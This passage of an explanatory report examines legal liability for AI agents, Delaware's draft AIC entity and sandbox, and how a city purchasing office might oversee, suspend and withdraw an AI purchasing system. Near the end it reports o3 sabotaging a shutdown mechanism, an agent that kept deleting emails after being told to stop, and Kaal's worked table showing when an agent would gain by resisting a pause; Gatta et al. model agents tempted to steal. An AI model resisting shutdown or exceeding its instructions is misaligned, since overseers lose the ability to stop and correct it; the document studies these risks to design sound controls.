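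The developer can fix a fault once for all its customers. It has less control over how they use the product, and it shouldn't have to pay because an official typed the wrong quantity. Its contract may also limit what it owes. If the limit is one year's licence fee of 30,000 euros, the city could have to pay the remaining 170,000 euros of the chair order. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, creates a claim that no contract can remove. But only human beings can be compensated under it, for harm such as injuries, so a city couldn't use it to recover the cost of the chairs.

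Insurance turns a rare large loss into a regular premium, and an insurer can refuse cover until the customer takes precautions. But policies cap payouts and exclude some losses, and an insurer needs some idea of how often a system fails before it can set a price.

A separate company could also hold a fund for the system's debts. Anyone with a claim would know where to look, and the owner's other creditors couldn't simply take the money. But limited liability normally limits victims to what is in the fund, as the *peculium* limited what a Roman slave's creditors could collect. Much of the debate about AI-run companies is about whether the benefits of the fund justify that limit.

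### Companies run by software

Some scholars think American law already allows such a company to operate with no human in charge. The best-known example is Bayern's route, in which a founder hands a limited liability company to software and then withdraws. In a 2023 essay in *Science*, John Nay, who runs the start-up Norm Ai, and a co-author argued that several states have no clear rule against a company that an AI agent runs alone (recounted in Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

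It is risky to build a business on the lack of a clear rule, because suppliers want to know before delivery whether a company can owe them money. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start a limited liability company there. Government Technology reports that she cited the "human touches" in Delaware's rules. A person could still form the company and leave the software to run it.

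*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It would hold property, make contracts and go to court. The paper opens with a householder who asks an AI agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults a rival company's model and sends out a cluster of cheaper agents. If one of them broke the router, the householder would struggle to work out which program to blame, but an A-corp would at least give her one defendant.

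### What the Delaware draft would create

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026), would put a similar idea into statute. It would create the AIC and a supervised trial, or "sandbox", in which to test it.

Each AIC would have one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. Under section 81-102, the word "person" includes the AI agent only where the word refers to the manager. This would give the agent no other standing, and the company would own the property and owe the debts. The draft therefore attaches personhood to the position of manager. If that position becomes vacant, the member has to appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime.

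| Matter | The AI agent, as manager | The member |
|---|---|---|
| Daily business | Runs it | Steps in only if there is no manager |
| Binding the company | May do so as its agent | May not do so merely by being the member |
| Starting a lawsuit in the company's name | No | Yes |
| Recording actions | In a signed record | In a signed record |
| Paying profits to the member | May decide to | May decide to |
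| Adding capital | No duty | Must keep the company adequately capitalized |
| Fiduciary duties | None listed | Loyalty and care |
| Closing the company | No | Yes, at any time |

Under section 81-702 of the draft, only the member may begin a case in the company's name, though the agent might manage a defence as part of the business. This is narrower than some descriptions of the plan. According to Spotlight Delaware, the principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said AI agents could file and defend lawsuits.

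Section 81-301 calls the manager "an agent of the AIC". Agents normally owe fiduciary duties, including loyalty, but the draft oddly lists none for the manager. A court might supply them, because ordinary legal principles would fill gaps in the statute. Even then, the manager couldn't pay compensation, because it has no money.

The member has money, and Section 81-405 places duties of loyalty and care on it, but those duties may be hard to enforce. The member owes them to the company, and only the member may sue on the company's behalf, so a member that ran down the company's safety budget would have to sue itself. A court-appointed receiver might bring the claim while winding up the company, but the draft doesn't settle this.

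The draft rules out Bayern's ownerless company, because an AIC without a member has to dissolve. It also prevents one AIC from owning another. But an ordinary Delaware limited liability company may be the member, and if Bayern is right, software could control that company. The member would need a human representative, but that role doesn't make the person liable for the AIC's debts. The state could refuse such an applicant during the trial.

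### Knowledge, intent and records

In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges had to look for a programmer's state of mind. Section 81-103 addresses this problem by presuming that the AI agent and its company know any fact the agent has, keeps or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". If the chair supplier were an AIC and its sales system had logged that the tender was for 400 chairs, the supplier could hardly claim that nobody knew the order for 4,000 was a mistake.

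The presumption covers a vast number of facts, because a language model can derive them if someone asks the right question. An AIC that sold a wood varnish might be held responsible for knowing about every hazard described in its training data, even if its manager had never considered any of them. A human shopkeeper wouldn't normally face such a presumption. The presumption helps victims, but it may lead to court disputes about what a model could have worked out.

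The draft also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen. This would help someone who has to prove intent, as in a fraud claim. But neither presumption applies to the member, so a court could find that the company knew about a danger without finding that its owner did.

The manager must record each action, and the member must keep the trial's business records for at least two years after its participation ends. Under the sandbox rules, a "record" includes everything the AI agent receives as input or creates as output, which helps anyone trying to reconstruct a mistake. But some people could bring claims against a dissolved AIC for up to three years after it published notice of its dissolution. If no other preservation duty applied, the member could delete the records while claims were still possible. Keeping them until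 the last claim expires would prevent this.

### Capital and the owner's shield

An AIC would be "adequately capitalized" only if it met all five parts of a test:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for its businesses.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, by more than a minimum capital amount.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or in investments it can quickly turn into cash.

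The secretary of state would set the minimum capital, but the draft gives no figure. The member must provide the initial capital in cash or similar assets, add more when necessary, and take no profits that would leave the company short of capital. A creditor may enforce the duty to add capital. Insurance is optional.

In return, the member doesn't owe the company's debts merely because it is the member. The shield has several limits:

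1. If the company lacked adequate capital when the harm occurred, a victim could argue that it was acting as the member's instrument or legal agent. The victim would still have to win that argument.
2. The member is liable if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft's definition of "wilful" includes cases where the violator should have known the law prohibited the conduct, so this exception is broader than it sounds.
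3. The member is liable if it caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.
4. Other laws may still make the member liable for its own conduct.

This is in some ways clearer than the present law. Barnard and Oh say on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that nobody knows when or why a court will make shareholders pay a judgment against their company. Accountants can check whether an AIC holds its minimum in cash, but they would find it much harder to check whether it has enough capital "for the businesses in which it is engaged", which is the requirement that matters most for a company that could cause a rare disaster.

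The duty to add capital could also remove the owner's limited liability. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 in cash loses a $5 million lawsuit. Its liabilities then exceed its assets, so it no longer meets the test. Read literally, the draft would require the owner to contribute about $5 million, and the winning party could enforce that duty as a creditor. But the draft also states that the company's debts are solely its own. A court would have to decide which clause prevails, and whether the owner could escape the duty by dissolving the company immediately. Legislators should settle this before the first AIC opens, because it determines whether the owner risks $100,000 or $5 million.

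### The supervised trial

To join the sandbox, an applicant must describe its product, its testing plan and how it would close the business. It must also prove that it can switch off the agent and that both the applicant and the proposed AIC have adequate capital. Only business entities formed in Delaware may apply, although the company chapter would allow an individual to be a member.

A committee of ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would decide. It could exempt a participant from specified state laws and licensing rules if the agency that enforces each one agreed. It couldn't waive criminal or consumer-protection law. Each test could last up to 24 months, the sandbox would run for 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it.

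The draft would let an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, so it doesn't exclude dangerous industries. When a reporter asked whether an AIC might operate a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz laughed and said he didn't believe a company would do that. The committee would presumably refuse such an application.

The state could stop a test quickly. The administrator, who would be the secretary of state or someone she appoints, could suspend a participant and order its AIC dissolved on reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Activity outside the approved plan and conduct harmful to the state's interests are also grounds. The participant could appeal to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs. The draft doesn't allow a further appeal, and it exempts the committee's decisions from judicial review under the state's Administrative Procedures Act.

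Speed is useful when a faulty agent is still placing orders. But the same official would set the minimum capital, help choose the participants, run the trial and chair the body that hears appeals. A court could review a suspension afterwards without delaying it.

### Who may deal with an AIC

A participant could test its product only with a "counterparty", which has to be an entity. That term includes companies, trusts and government bodies but excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore sell chairs to a city but not to a parent, and a shop like Andon Market, which sells to the public, wouldn't fit the trial.

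Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that the trial is temporary, that the state doesn't endorse it and that a liability shield applies. It must also explain how to complain. It doesn't have to disclose how much capital it has or whether it has caused accidents, though the committee could require both.

Individuals can still be harmed as bystanders even if an AIC can't take them as customers. Suppose an AIC sells a school chairs that collapse and injure a pupil. The school chose to deal with the AIC and could have asked the member for a guarantee before buying. Delaware courts expect businesses to do this. In *Cornell Glasgow v Nichols*, as JD Supra explains, the Court of Chancery upheld the owners' protection because sophisticated parties can allocate such risks by contract. That reasoning doesn't apply to the pupil, so an AIC's capital should depend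 mainly on the harm it could do to people who never chose to deal with it.

### The debate over the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez published their case for the AIC in July 2026. They argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever legislators do, and that a legal entity provides a definite party to hold responsible and to seek damages from. If the United States doesn't provide such an entity, they expect the activity to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They add that people also contested the modern corporation before it became ordinary.

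Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the plan, makes a similar argument. Spotlight Delaware reports that he cited Morgan Stanley giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms, and said it was unclear who was accountable when agents' transactions went wrong.

However, an existing business that uses an AI agent can already be sued. Moving the agent into an AIC would add a second defendant with less money and might protect the business. The argument is stronger for agents with no visible owner, but anyone who wants to run one anonymously is unlikely to enter a supervised trial that requires a named owner and a cash deposit. A better reason for the trial is that it could produce evidence about how AI-run companies fail.

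Critics have concentrated on the liability shield. The Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker thinks it is too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts an AIC would give its owner the intended protection at all. The unclear duty to add capital is one good reason for doubt. Jenkins objects to the aim itself, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

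The usual argument for limited liability is that it encourages people to invest in risky but useful businesses. But in an ordinary company, a manager who carelessly injures someone can be personally liable, even if the shareholders aren't. An AIC's manager is software, so the draft would keep the owner's protection while removing one of the people a victim could otherwise sue.

Several of the plan's supporters stand to gain from it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez would oversee the trial. She has said that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Taxes and fees on companies already bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue. These interests are a reason to have someone independent set the capital requirement, though they don't make the draft bad. A state that earns fees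 from each new company has an incentive to set the requirement low, especially if most victims live elsewhere.

Outsiders might find it hard to judge the results. As Quinn reports, the draft would exempt many records from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test, but interim reports would be optional. Trade secrets may deserve protection, but other businesses need accident reports to decide whether to deal with an AIC.

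James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, opened an inquiry on 26 October 2026. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, he cited potential harm and a lack of transparency. He wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. TechSpot reports that Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

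In December 2026 the AIC was still a proposal. Nobody had introduced the draft in Delaware's General Assembly by 19 November, when Quinn wrote, and there is no sign that anyone has done so since. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it would impose a tax and fees, three-fifths of the members of each house would have to vote for it.

### A $20,000 precaution

An example shows why the capital requirement matters. Suppose an AIC with $100,000 of capital runs a cleaning robot in an office building. The robot has a 1 per cent chance of starting a fire in the coming year that causes $5 million in harm to the neighbours. The owner could remove the risk with a better battery, which costs $20,000.

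The expected harm is 1 per cent of $5 million, or $50,000. Spending $20,000 to avoid it would leave society $30,000 better off.

The owner, however, can lose at most the $100,000 in the company in a fire, if the shield holds and the company has no insurance. One per cent of that is $1,000, so the owner would be spending $20,000 to save $1,000. An owner who cared only about money would refuse, leaving the neighbours with the other $49,000 of expected harm.

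| Capital at risk | Owner's expected saving | Is the battery worth buying for the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | No |
| $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| $2 million | $20,000 | It breaks even |
| $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |

Any capital requirement above $2 million would persuade the owner to buy this battery, but fully compensating the neighbours if a fire happened anyway would take $5 million. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the capital is meant to encourage care, pay victims or both.

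Compulsory insurance could do both without tying up $5 million in cash. A policy for the uncovered $4.9 million would cost about $49,000 a year, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. If the insurer waived the premium for robots with the better battery, the owner would save $49,000 on insurance and $1,000 in expected losses. But if the insurer couldn't tell which battery a robot had, it would charge the same either way and the owner would again save only $1,000.

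The draft's exceptions might not change the owner's decision. Skipping an optional battery isn't fraud, and cleaning offices is within the company's purpose. If the owner had personally rejected the battery, the neighbours could sue it for its own carelessness. That gives the owner a reason to leave the decision to the AI manager, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage.

### Splitting a business into small companies

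Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies these incentives in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it is compatible with efficient care, meaning that people take the precautions that are worth their cost.

Zucca's first concern is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Owners can therefore divide a business among many companies, each with little capital, which makes a capital requirement for each company ineffective.

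Suppose the owner of the cleaning business has 50 robots and has to provide $100,000 of capital for each. If one company owns all of them, it has $5 million and can pay for one fire in full. If a separate company owns each robot, the owner has still provided $5 million in total, but the victims of a fire can collect only $100,000. The owner therefore loses 2 per cent as much from the same fire.

Requiring each company to hold a few more robots doesn't help much. If each held five, victims could collect $500,000, leaving 90 per cent of the harm unpaid. Zucca likewise finds that companies with only a few units keep most of the liability shield.

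He would combine the liability of entities under common control, so all 50 companies would have to contribute to the $5 million. This rule suits AI companies better than ordinary ones because AI companies are easier to split. Copies of one AI agent could run 50 AICs, whereas 50 human-run companies need managers and accounts.

The Delaware draft doesn't limit how many AICs one member may own, and it has no rule that combines their debts. During the trial, the committee could notice the splitting because participants must submit a separate application for each innovation. That protection might end if the trial goes well, because Patibanda-Sanchez wants to then move the AIC into the state's permanent law. A permanent statute should include Zucca's rule from the start.

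### One defect in many companies

Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose 100 owners each run one cleaning robot with the original 1 per cent risk of a $5 million fire. If the fires are independent, an insurer can expect about one a year. A $50,000 premium from each owner brings in $5 million, enough to cover the losses in an average year.

Now suppose all 100 robots use the same AI model, and the whole 1 per cent risk comes from a possible defect in it. In 99 years out of 100 no buildings burn, but in the other year all 100 do, and the harm is $500 million. The average is still $5 million a year, but the insurer would need 100 years of premiums at once to pay for the fires. The companies' own capital would cover $10 million, or 2 per cent of the harm.

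Zucca argues that risk pooling fails when systems share a defect of this kind, and that the developer's incentives then become decisive. The owners can't inspect the model, but the developer could repair it for all of them. Yet he finds that under current rules the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm these defects cause.

He compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The rules require the lender to keep at least 5 per cent of the risk, so that it has a reason to check the borrowers. With AI entities, the developer is in the lender's position, and the victims are like investors who never agreed to buy and can't set a price.

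A 5 per cent share of the unpaid damages would give the developer little reason to fix the defect. Suppose it could remove the defect with $2 million of testing. If it had to pay 5 per cent of the $490 million that the robot companies couldn't pay, it would owe $24.5 million. At a 1 per cent risk, that is an expected cost of $245,000, so the developer would save money by skipping the testing, even though the testing would prevent $5 million in expected harm.

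The developer would need to bear about 41 per cent of the unpaid loss before this one test was worth buying. But in practice a developer can always test a bit more, and it will stop too early unless it bears almost all the loss that further testing would prevent. Zucca concludes that the developer should bear nearly all of the loss the deployers can't pay. If outsiders can't observe its safety work, he thinks it should bear the full harm.

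Ordinary capital rules might miss the worst shared failures. Insurance regulators often use a 99.5 per cent standard, which requires a firm to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Suppose the developer had to meet this standard and reduced the annual risk of the shared defect from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, or one year in 250. The disaster would then be too rare to count towards the capital requirement, so the developer could hold much less capital. Removing the remaining 0.4 per cent would prevent another $2 million a year in expected harm but wouldn't reduce the requirement further. Zucca would therefore judge capital rules by the care they encourage as well as by whether firms stay solvent.

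His analysis is a strong objection to an AIC that relies only on its own capital, but it is less conclusive about developers. Fear of losing customers or of a regulator may make developers more careful than their legal bills alone would. Full liability might drive out small developers and people who publish models for free, because they couldn't hold hundreds of millions of dollars in reserve. Courts would also have to distinguish a defect in the model from a mistake by the business that used it. The Delaware draft adds no rule on developer liability, so victims would have to rely on existing law.

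### Paying for the purchasing system's mistakes

The purchasing office needs an agreement with the software company about who ultimately bears each loss. It doesn't need an AIC, because the city already has a budget and suppliers can sue the city.

| Harm | Who pays the victim | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| A binding order for too many chairs | The city, which owes the price | The software company if its product misread the quantity; otherwise the city |
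| A supplier's wasted work on an order that doesn't bind the city | The city, under the supply contract | The same |
| An unfair ranking | The city, if the bidder has a valid claim | The software company if it hid a commission or a known fault |
| A leak of confidential bids | The city | The software company and its insurer if the product caused the leak |

The spending limits help set the amount of cover. If the system may commit the city to at most 100,000 euros a month, and officials check the orders monthly, the contract should make the company liable for at least 100,000 euros of faulty orders. A licence that caps liability at the 30,000-euro annual fee would fall well short. A data leak could cost far more than a bad order, so it needs separate cover. The office should also ask whether the insurer could still pay if the same fault affected 200 cities in one week.

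If an AIC ever bids to supply the chairs, the office should check its finances and its owner. The contract could require a guarantee from the owner, recent proof of the AIC's capital and notice if that capital falls. It should also name whoever will honour a five-year guarantee on the chairs after a 24-month trial ends. The Delaware draft would require the owner to perform continuing duties or find someone else to do so, but the city should know who that will be before the trial ends. The pupils can't negotiate any of this, so the office should insist on insurance that pays injured people directly.

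## Reviewing the role and withdrawing it

Before the office can review the role, it has to know what system is now filling it. The office's contract and insurance cover the system it approved in January. By December the software company may have replaced the model, connected the system to a new price-comparison tool and started running ten copies, all under the same product name.

### What holds the role

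An updated AI agent is harder to identify as the same agent than a human buyer who has returned from a training course. *How to Count AIs* compares the updated agent to the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replace its planks one at a time until none of the originals remains. An agent may get a new model, then new instructions, then new memories, with no single change that makes it a different agent. Two identical copies can also diverge within hours if they receive different tasks.

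The paper distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the software that shares a set of goals. Thin identity is enough to decide who pays for a bad order, but the office also needs to know exactly what it tested to decide whether its approval still holds.

| The role belongs to | After a model update | If there are ten copies |
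|---|---|---|
| A model version | The role ends | Every copy holds it, including other customers' |
| A deployed system, with its tools and instructions | Someone has to decide whether it is still the same system | Each separate installation needs approval |
| A registered identifier | The role continues, whatever now runs under the number | The copies can share one number and one spending cap |
| The firm that operates the system | The role continues, and the firm may swap products freely | The firm answers for all of them |

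Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier for AI agents that works like a car's number plate. A supplier could trace it through a registry to a responsible person without seeing that person's name in every transaction. A linked profile would list the agent's underlying model, the tests it has passed, its provider and the scope of its authority. The registry would also have to record when agents are copied or merged, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Werbach also proposes registering AI agents, in a system modelled on company registration.

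An identifier alone won't show that the software has changed, just as a number plate stays on a car after someone replaces the engine. The office should keep the powers with the purchasing post, as in Kurki's manuscript foundation. The appointment should name the identifier, the exact configuration the office tested and the firm responsible for it.

The software company should then need fresh approval for any of these changes:

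- a new or retrained model;
- a tool that can spend money, send messages or bring in outside information;
- a change to the standing instructions that could affect a ranking;
- a higher limit or a new category of goods;
- a new operator.

It could make smaller changes, such as updating a price list, if it logs them and the system still passes the office's tests. One useful test is to rerun 200 old tenders. If an update changes the winner in nine of them, an official should read those nine before approving the update.

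An overall accuracy score would be a poor basis for reviewing the role. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76 per cent reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. An update that barely changes the score could therefore increase the amount of work officials have to review by about a third.

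### Whether human review catches mistakes

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, on the assumption that the person will notice errors. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a study of 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, similarly treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need testing.

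Recent experiments give Green's argument a good deal of support. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Requiring some participants to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

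*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a setup closer to the purchasing role. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second left this to an AI reviewer. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

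The third group's 35 members set four rules each and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which mostly postponed the decision. They faced 245 overreaching actions between them, of which 148, or about 60 per cent, went ahead. A person had approved 133 of those. The group that judged every action blocked 20 percentage points more, but roughly 40 per cent still went ahead.

Training may help. In an identification task described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. But expertise does not fully protect people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came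 from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for some real jobs. Dratsch and colleagues gave participants wrong suggestions far more often than a good product would, and the Swedish screening trial found that radiologists working with a real system detected more cancers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. The size of the effect also varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

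The best counter-example comes from court work. If a debtor doesn't answer a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and someone has to check that the papers support the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers with an AI assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed, 48 per cent fewer about the debtor's address and 47 per cent fewer about the date of the last payment. They also worked 24 to 34 per cent faster on most requirements.

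That assistant supplied citations, so a reviewer could check one fact at a time. By contrast, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks couldn't reveal them. The purchasing system should therefore show its reviewer the page where the furniture maker promised delivery in four weeks. "Does this page say four weeks or four months?" is a much better question than "Approve this ranking?" Rejecting an order should take no more clicks than approving one.

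### Signs that the role has outgrown its terms

An official who approves 998 of every 1,000 proposals from an AI system has usually left the system with what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. The system selects the supplier, the price and the quantity, and the official signs. A supplier that understood this would ignore the official and learn which offers the system selects.

The office can look for this in its own records, though each sign may have a harmless cause.

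| Sign | What the records might show | A harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | Officials changed 2 of the last 1,000 orders | The system makes very few mistakes |
| Reviews too short to read the file | An official approved a 60-page tender in 40 seconds | She had already read it on paper |
| Exceptions that become routine | Officials waived the limit 30 times this month, up from once in January | A flood damaged several schools |
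| Nobody can explain a decision | The official can only repeat the system's written reasons | The person who decided is on leave and left notes |

Volume is a common cause of the first two, and an office that praises its fastest reviewer encourages 40-second approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that oversight is first a problem of organisation and only then of screen design. Reviewers have to know that they may override the system, and overriding it mustn't hurt their careers when managers count how many files they clear.

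More overrides help only if the officials choose well. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models shoppers whose AI agents steer them towards worse products. If shoppers ignore the agent 10 per cent of the time and pick the best product themselves, the harm falls by 9 per cent. If they do so half the time, it falls by 59 per cent. In the model, people who override the agent always choose correctly, so a real office would probably do worse.

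### Thirty-five wrong orders

Suppose 50 of the system's 1,000 orders, or 5 per cent, are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong orders, they stop 15 and 35 go through. The review reduces the error rate only from 5 to 3.5 per cent.

The override rate in this example is 1.5 per cent, assuming the reviewers never reject a good order. An excellent reviewer checking a system that makes only 15 mistakes would have the same rate. The office can't tell these two situations apart by counting overrides.

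An institution can estimate the total number of wrong orders by adding test orders with known mistakes, which the ordering software will never send. If officials catch 12 of 40 test orders, their catch rate is 30 per cent, so the 15 real mistakes they found imply a total of roughly 50. With only 40 tests, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 45 per cent, which would mean between 33 and 83 wrong orders. The test mistakes also have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors, such as an order for a million chairs, would inflate the catch rate.

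The office may be able to catch more mistakes without hiring anyone. Reading 1,000 orders for three minutes each takes 50 hours. In the same time, officials could spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest orders. If those 200 include 40 of the 50 mistakes and slower reading catches 70 per cent of them, the officials stop 28 and 22 go through. They should still read a small random sample of the other 800, or they may not find out if their idea of "risky" is wrong.

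### Expiry, suspension and taking over

The role should end after 12 months unless the head of purchasing renews it after reading the test results. With an expiry date, a role that everyone has forgotten about ends by itself. The expiry date shouldn't fall in the week before schools reopen, when people would be afraid to let the role lapse.

Some events can't wait for an annual review. The office should write its suspension triggers down in advance, while it has no pressing reason to ignore them:

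- the system sends an order above its limit;
- the software company changes the model without approval;
- someone outside the office obtains a confidential bid;
- officials catch fewer than half of the test orders two months running.

The last trigger suspends the system when its supervisors are failing, even if the system has made no serious mistake. An office that starts at 30 per cent would have to improve its review before it could use the system.

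Several people should be able to act on a trigger. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that helps assess applicants. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation. Staff who monitor the whole system can issue a warning or stop the system, and compliance staff can stop it and propose a fix. In the purchasing office, a buyer could reject one order, while the head of purchasing and the city's auditor could each suspend the role. Restarting it should require both of them. Delaware's draft gives its administrator a similarly quick power to suspend.

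The mechanism for stopping the system, like the spending limit, has to work outside the AI model. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The city should cancel the system's signing key and have the ordering software refuse its requests, so that the stop works even if the model doesn't follow instructions.

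Suspending an AI system is only realistic if someone else can do its work. Staff who haven't placed an order by hand for two years may have forgotten how, or may no longer have the passwords. A purchasing office could turn its system off for one day every three months and have staff place the orders. If this causes chaos, the office will know that it isn't ready to suspend the system in an emergency.

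Withdrawing the role doesn't cancel what the system has already done. Suppose that on the day of suspension 12 orders are awaiting delivery, two tenders are open and the furniture maker's lawsuit is still going on. The office should:

1. Tell every approved supplier that the system can no longer order, since a supplier that hasn't heard may still be able to rely on apparent authority.
2. Check the 12 orders, then confirm or query each one with its supplier.
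3. Give both tenders to an official, who starts again from the original bids.
4. Keep the old software version, its settings and its logs until the lawsuit ends.

The software company's contract has to support the last step. Otherwise the company could delete the old version as soon as the city stopped paying for it.

### Kaal on pauses and reputation

A more capable system might try to prevent its suspension. *How to Count AIs* cites 2025 tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. These models are old and the situations were artificial, but the tests justify asking what would make a system accept suspension.

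In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), Wulf Kaal, a law professor at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, sets aside whether agents should have rights and starts from an agent that has earned a record of good work. Because the agent can lose that record, it may behave better. It may also accept a temporary pause if people preserve the record and whatever it needs to resume, much as a shopkeeper might close for an inspection and keep her licence rather than fight the inspector and risk losing the shop.

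A made-up example shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose an agent values its record at 100 and the work it would miss during a pause at 10. If it resists the pause, it has a 30 per cent chance of losing both and a 70 per cent chance of keeping both, so resisting is worth 77 on average (70 per cent of 110).

| Situation | Value of accepting | Value of resisting | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
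| Short pause with a safe record | 100 | 77 | Accept |
| The missed work is urgent and worth 50 | 100 | 105 | Resist |
| The pause has no end date, which halves the record's value | 50 | 77 | Resist |
| A 30 per cent chance that someone wrongly destroys the record during the pause | 70 | 77 | Resist |

The last three rows correspond to Kaal's conditions. The agent must be able to postpone enough of what it wants, the pause must end, and the record must be safe from mistakes and from people who would gain by destroying it. Kaal therefore cares about who can stop the record from being wrongfully destroyed, since a promise to preserve it would give little protection if a rival supplier or the software company could quietly erase it. Detection also matters, because if an agent that resisted had a 60 per cent chance of losing everything, accepting would be better in all four rows.

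A valuable record can also make misconduct more tempting. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it more business, and therefore more money to steal. In one of the paper's examples, an honest agent earns 6 per cent of the money it handles in each period, a dishonest one can take 70 per cent once, and each period's income counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. An agent that handles 100,000 euros a period would value its future honest income at about 60,000 euros, less than the 70,000 it could steal. With ten times the business, the gain from stealing would also be ten times larger. This calculation leaves out the small cost and value of starting again under a new name.

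A deposit can make honest work more profitable than stealing. If an agent that cheats forfeits a deposit worth 30 per cent of the money it handles, stealing brings in only 40,000 euros, while honest work is still worth about 51,000 after the cost of tying up the deposit. But Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits give honest agents less reason to put effort into good service.

Kaal's incentive also depends on what is preserved. *How to Count AIs* points out that a promise to keep a copy will persuade an agent to accept shutdown only if the copy shares its goals. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers set in training, partly because of concerns about resistance to shutdown. Preserving the weights won't reassure an agent whose goals depend on its instructions and memories unless those are kept too.

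### Incentives for the people behind the system

On the simpler view, penalties should fall on the people and firms that build and use the system. If the purchasing system keeps operating after a suspension, the software company should pay. This doesn't require knowing the system's goals. Desai (2026) adds that ordinary software architecture can restrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than law restrains a human one. For example, cancelling a system's signing key works even if the risk to its reputation has no effect on its behavior.

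*How to Count AIs* objects that nobody would be content to punish only Walmart if one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. The employee knows his own plans and can easily stop himself, while Walmart can't watch everyone. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for AI agents whose owners can't predict their decisions. It is weaker for a purchasing system, because an institution can test the system on 200 old tenders before using it and make it impossible for it to act outside its role, which an employer can't do with an employee.

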